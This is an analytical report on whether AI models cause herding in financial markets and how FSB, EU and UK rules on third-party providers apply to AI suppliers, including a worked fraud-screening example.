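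The experiment does not test whether AI agents respond alike, but in the uncertain version, three of the four models followed their hint every time, so nearly all the agents would have made the same trade if they had received the same hint. Hansen and Lee warned that markets could become more correlated if firms use AI to interpret news. They also found the kind of quirk that could mislead many firms at once. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

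Ross and colleagues tested how a common signal affects a simulated market. They used one language model at a time and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI agents. When the information was accurate, more AI agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. They then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

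Agreement can therefore help or harm a market, depending on whether the shared information is true. But the test was severe. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage came from agents following instructions. The market also had no informed people who could profit by betting against the agents.

How developers train an AI system also matters. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund that could fail if too many left. Some investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. During training, staying sometimes lost them everything, while leaving always paid a little. All of them learned to leave, even when the fund was sound. Language models never left a sound fund. They also do not always act alike, even when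 they are identical and have identical instructions. When the fund's condition was middling, such models made different guesses about what the others would do, and so made different decisions.

Giving the language models slightly different information each about the fund made their decisions more alike, because it helped them guess what others would do. This counts against Foucault's argument that varied data leads to varied behaviour, at least when investors are trying to predict one another.

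On the same panel as Foucault, the investor Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which AI traders could watch the whole market and adapt to it. According to the Atlanta Fed's transcript, the market began to move in step and go through repeated crises when these traders made up only about 6% of it. Kedrosky called the work purely experimental, and the result probably depends heavily on how closely the simulated traders watch one another.

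In laboratory studies like these, researchers can identify what causes a model to herd because they can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. But the studies cannot show how often the conditions that cause herding occur at real firms, how much money follows the models' advice or how often a manager steps in. The models also change quickly, and the four that Hansen and Lee used are now several generations old. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

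### Did AI amplify the 2024 market correction?

Moloney, Schindler's deputy, argued in *Mind the speed* that AI-driven trading algorithms can amplify herding, "as seen during the 2024 market correction when simultaneous sell-offs exacerbated market volatility". The speech, on the Financial Stability Board's website, gives no exact date, data or source for this.

He most likely meant early August 2024. Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell 12% on 5 August, its worst day since 1987. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets elsewhere. The yen rose after the Bank of Japan raised interest rates, and weak American employment figures frightened investors. Those who had borrowed yen faced losses and demands for collateral, and many had to sell at once. The Nikkei regained about 10% the next day.

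This was certainly a simultaneous sell-off, but borrowing explains it well without AI, much as it explains the British bond crisis that Schindler described to insurers. Algorithms carry out a large share of trades in modern markets, so they were surely involved in the selling. But to show that AI made it worse, Moloney would have needed evidence that AI systems decided to sell, that they did so for similar reasons, and that prices would have fallen less without them.

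Moloney's claim may be true, but he gave no good reason to believe it, and the FSB's own reports do not support it. The November 2024 report, published three months after the episode, does not mention it when discussing market correlations. In October 2025, seven months after Moloney spoke, the FSB wrote that there was "still little empirical evidence that AI-driven market correlations affect market outcomes".

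### Why regulators struggle to measure correlation

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities are looking. The FSB's survey of its members in early 2025 received 28 responses, and only a few respondents collected data on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half collected any AI data annually, and none did so more often, even though a sell-off can be over in a day.

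Even with more data, the effect of AI would be hard to separate from everything else that moves prices. When many funds sell after bad news, they may have used similar models or all drawn the right conclusion. Regulators rarely know which trades relied on AI, and a statistical pattern from calm markets may not hold in a crisis.

The FSB cited one promising approach, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who studied what happened to share trading when ChatGPT went down. They found that the outages were linked to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. The link suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect the market, but not that it makes them trade in the same direction.

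According to the FSB, direct measures, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, do not yet exist. It suggested substitutes, including how much autonomy firms give their models and how many firms use each popular model. Even counting users is difficult, because some firms call a supplier's model their own after modifying it, while others call it a third-party model.

A count could also overstate or understate how alike firms will act, because funds using the same model with different data may trade differently, and funds using different models may make the same mistake. Comparing the models' errors directly would be more informative, and Kim and colleagues pointed out that public leaderboards already hold much of the data needed. But leaderboards test models as developers release them. A bank adds its own data, instructions and limits, and its competitors cannot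 see how the adapted model behaves.

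## The 2023 toolkit on third-party risk and how far it covers AI

The FSB's main guidance on outside suppliers is the toolkit that Schindler presented in draft in July 2023. The final version, *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023), came out that December. It is a non-binding collection of methods that firms and regulators may consider using. It is technology-neutral, so the same guidance applies to a payroll company, a data centre and an AI model. It has no chapter on AI, but a footnote lists machine learning libraries, the ready-made code programmers use to build models, as an example of a third-party service.

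Schindler had used the phrase "by extension" to link better management at each firm to a safer system. The FSB dropped that phrase from the aims in the final version and wrote instead that the toolkit should also strengthen financial authorities' ability to monitor the system and make it more resilient. This is an improvement, because a regulator can see some dangers that no single firm can.

### What the toolkit contains

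The toolkit opens with common definitions, which affect how much the rest covers. A third-party service relationship is a "formal arrangement" under which a provider supplies a service to a financial firm. Whether a service is critical depends on the firm, so the same chatbot may be critical to one bank and trivial to another. A systemic third-party dependency exists once a financial authority has found that losing the service could affect financial stability, a judgement banks don't have to make.

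The tools for firms follow the stages of a contract. Before signing, a bank assesses how critical the service is by considering which operations would rely on it, how long they could run without it, how sensitive the data is and how easily the bank could replace the provider. It then checks the provider's finances, security, subcontractors and recovery plans. In the contract, it can ask for audit rights, prompt notice of incidents, conditions on subcontracting and help with moving to a competitor. It also keeps a register of all its suppliers.

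The bank also prepares a continuity plan for operating while the service is down and an exit plan for leaving the provider. The FSB separates the two because an exit usually takes too long to help in a sudden outage. The FSB sets no limit on how far a firm may depend on one provider, and accepts that a firm may reasonably judge the market leader safer than several smaller suppliers.

Authorities can start by pooling the firms' registers to find services that many of them use. They then consider how critical those services are, how large the firms are and how quickly the firms could switch. If an authority finds a systemic risk, it can compare how firms using the same provider manage it, or rehearse an outage with the whole sector and the provider. Some authorities also have legal power to supervise important providers directly, but the FSB did not express a preference for this approach.

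For providers that operate in many countries, the FSB suggested that authorities share information, hold joint exercises and perhaps eventually carry out joint examinations. It noted that some existing agreements between regulators do not cover information about unregulated providers. Most AI developers and cloud companies are unregulated in this sense.

### How it would work for one bank

Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to screen payments for fraud. A specialist AI company developed the model, but the bank accesses it through a cloud company and has a contract only with that company. The cloud company is then the third party, and the developer is a supplier further down the chain.

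The bank would probably class the service as critical, because it cannot safely release payments without the service. Its register would record what the service does, why it is critical, which customer data it receives and where the provider processes that data, and would list the developer as a key subcontractor. The bank could also negotiate a right to advance notice when the developer replaces the model. Such notice matters more for AI than for most software, because a new version may flag different payments even though nothing has broken. The toolkit's suggestion that contracts cover "material changes to the services" fits model updates well, though the toolkit does not mention them.

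For continuity, the bank could keep its older fraud software and some human reviewers, and regularly test whether they can handle a full day's payments. It could also prepare a second model.

The supervisor can combine the registers of twenty banks and learn what no single bank could know. It might find that fourteen use the same cloud company, that nine of those use the same developer's model, and that all nine have chosen the same rival model as their backup. If the rival has spare computing power for only three of them, six banks would have no working backup in a joint outage, even though each bank's plan looks sound on its own. A sector-wide exercise could reveal the problem beforehand.

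Some of the risk would remain invisible to both the bank and the supervisor. If the developer rents computers from another company and keeps that confidential, neither may realise that the main model and the backup run in the same data centre. The supervisor may also know little about banks abroad that would compete for the same backup.

The registers also would not show whether the banks' models miss the same frauds. Suppose criminals split up payments so that they look like ordinary business. If models from several developers all miss this, the trick works at all twenty banks, including those that chose a less popular supplier to be safe. Because the service is running and the provider is meeting its contract, there may be no incident to report until customers notice that their money is gone.

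### Applying the toolkit to generative AI

In its October 2025 report on monitoring AI, the FSB used the toolkit's criteria to suggest what authorities could measure. The table gives one indicator for each criterion and applies it to the twenty banks, using invented figures.

| Criterion | Indicator | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications that come from third parties | One at each bank: the fraud model |
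| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or closely connected providers | Fourteen on the cloud company, nine on the developer |
| Substitutability | Estimated cost and time of switching | Three months for a bank that switches alone |
| Systemic relevance | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI | 60% |

A supervisor can learn much more from these figures together than from a count of AI users, because nine small banks that could switch within a day would be far less worrying than nine large ones that need three months.

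However, the figures depend on how accurately firms answer. The FSB found that authorities that try to measure criticality mostly rely on firms' own assessments, and that their surveys generally leave out the AI companies. Substitutability is especially hard to measure. The FSB suggested comparing the price and performance of widely used models, partly with public leaderboards. This is easy to do, but it shows only that a similar model exists, not how quickly banks could switch to it.

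Some authorities told the FSB that staying neutral about technology was in tension with assessing risks specific to AI. A neutral framework can make it harder to examine problems such as the lack of transparency in pre-trained models. The authorities the FSB interviewed still preferred neutral rules and planned to rely on their existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary.

### Models without a contract

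A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer beyond a standard licence. In that case the bank has nobody to audit and no right to be told about flaws, and the model may not count as a "formal arrangement". The FSB recognised in 2025 that pre-trained models often involve no formal contract but still create third-party risk, and gave this as a reason to follow the toolkit's broad approach, which goes beyond traditional outsourcing.

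That is a reasonable reading of the toolkit's purpose, though it strains the definition. The toolkit suggests that firms ask software suppliers for a list of the components in their products, including open-source ones. A bank could list its downloaded models in the same way. The missing contract matters less for outages, since the bank can run the model itself, than for hidden flaws, which may affect every firm that downloaded the model.

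### Exit plans without an exit

An exit plan is useful only if the bank has an alternative to switch to. The FSB acknowledged that some critical services are hard to replace and that a quick exit may not be feasible without undue cost or risk. In 2025 it added that firms often have to choose between using the leading pre-trained models and not using generative AI. For fraud checks, the most realistic alternative may therefore be older software, which works only if the bank has kept it running and retained people who understand it.

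Firms find such plans difficult even for ordinary technology. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that many firms struggle to show that they could leave a provider in an emergency and keep important services running. They often have not fully mapped the systems, data flows and subcontractors involved.

Suppliers can also make testing harder. The FSB's 2023 consultation on the draft toolkit drew 26 responses, four from third-party providers. Cloud companies objected that joint tests with individual customers might be unworkable, according to the FSB's overview of the responses, *Enhancing Third-Party Management and Oversight* (2023). Most respondents also opposed having providers report incidents directly to financial authorities, arguing that banks could better judge the effect on their own business. Each bank can, but the provider is the first to know how many customers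 are affected. In the final version, the FSB kept direct reporting as an option for incidents that could threaten financial stability.

### Different providers, similar mistakes

The toolkit's most important limit for AI is its focus on disruption and failure. Its definitions of a critical service and a systemic dependency both concern what happens when a service breaks down. One remedy it suggests for concentration is to use different providers, or a main provider and a backup. This can keep payments moving in an outage but may do little about shared mistakes, which Kim, Ross and their colleagues found even among models from different companies.

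The FSB never meant the toolkit to solve this problem. The FSB treats market correlations as a separate vulnerability, which regulators can address by limiting how much firms borrow, testing whether banks could survive a sudden fall in prices, and letting exchanges pause trading. These measures reduce the damage when many firms sell together, whether or not AI is the reason. But they do not make the models less alike, and they do little about a fraud that every bank's model misses.

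The toolkit could still help indirectly if registers recorded the name and version of each model. Authorities could then count each model's users, which the FSB proposed as a rough substitute for measuring correlation.

### The case for flexible guidance

The toolkit is useful for AI in large part because it is flexible. The FSB finished it about a year after the launch of ChatGPT and could still apply its criteria to generative AI in 2025. Detailed rules for 2023 cloud contracts would probably have become outdated sooner. FSB members also have different laws, and a small lender that uses AI to sort emails doesn't need the same plans as a global bank. Strict rules might even increase concentration if only the largest suppliers could afford to answer audits from hundreds of banks.

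This argument works best for preparations a bank can make alone, such as keeping a fallback or testing its plans, and is weaker for anything that requires the provider's consent. A medium-sized bank is unlikely to persuade a leading AI developer to reveal its suppliers or admit inspectors. The FSB acknowledged that firms may be in a weak bargaining position, and thought clear regulatory expectations about contracts could partly correct this. A provider has more reason to agree when every bank makes the same demand with a regulator's backing, and purely optional guidance loses some of that pressure.

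### The sound practices of 2026

The FSB later wrote 12 sound practices for financial firms specifically on AI, which it published for comment in June 2026 and finalised in October. They are not binding either. Four concern governance, six managing risks as firms develop and use AI, and the last two cyber, technology and third-party risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

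Under the draft practice on third parties, firms should manage risks from outside AI, focusing on performance, transparency, data quality, supply chains, concentration and business continuity, according to the law firm Linklaters. The toolkit already covered the last three at length. The focus on transparency and data quality suits AI better, because a model can run without interruption and still give bad answers. The FSB also told firms to consider carefully whether to buy a model or develop their own, and where traditional AI would do instead of agents, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*.

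Better testing should remove some of the mistakes that firms share. But Linklaters does not list similarity to other firms' models among the concerns for the third-party practice, and a firm could hardly assess that similarity because it cannot examine its competitors' systems. The FSB also did not develop the practices to address risks from frontier AI, although some would help firms respond to them, as the law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out. The practices therefore only partly address the attacks on shared providers that worried Bailey in August.

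The FSB (2026) lists the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, generally supported the draft but did not want it to create prescriptive expectations for supervisors to enforce. It asked the FSB to keep the practices technology-neutral and to make clear that firms could reuse their existing frameworks for third-party risk. It also wanted more attention to firms other than banks, which is relevant to herding by investment funds.

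GFMA had some reason to worry about how supervisors would use the practices. The law firm Skadden wrote in its guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), that they were likely to influence supervision even though they set no new international standard. That influence would help anyone who wants firms to follow them. Reusing existing frameworks would save firms work, but a framework built around outages can easily leave out shared errors.

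Bailey delivered the finished practices to the G20 with his letter of 12 October 2026, ahead of a meeting in Bangkok. A note on stablecoins accompanied them, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the FSB highlighted risks including volatile government bonds, private credit and AI. Lai (2026) writes in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the practices are meant to help firms benefit from AI and manage its risks "in ways that support the resilience of the financial system". This aim is close to the idea behind "by extension" in the draft toolkit.

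### Binding oversight in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK have gone further than the FSB by giving authorities legal powers over the providers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can name a technology company as critical to finance, demand information from it, inspect it and penalize it if it refuses to cooperate. They cannot directly force the company to follow their recommendations, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using its service.

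The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include any company that specialises in developing foundation models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the fraud example, the EU could therefore inspect the cloud company but would have no direct power over the model's developer. The gap is smaller when the cloud company also develops the model, as Google and Microsoft sometimes do.

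A 2023 UK law lets the Bank of England and the financial regulators directly oversee a limited number of outside providers, which the Treasury selects. According to the software company Escode, most cloud and software companies will remain outside the regime, and financial firms stay responsible for managing their own suppliers. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had still not named any providers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate important AI and cloud providers.

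Either regime could cover an AI developer if enough financial firms came to depend on it. Supervisors could then examine its data centres, security and recovery plans without relying on each bank's contract. But like the toolkit, both laws deal mainly with the resilience of the provider's service, and neither requires supervisors to compare one developer's errors with another's.
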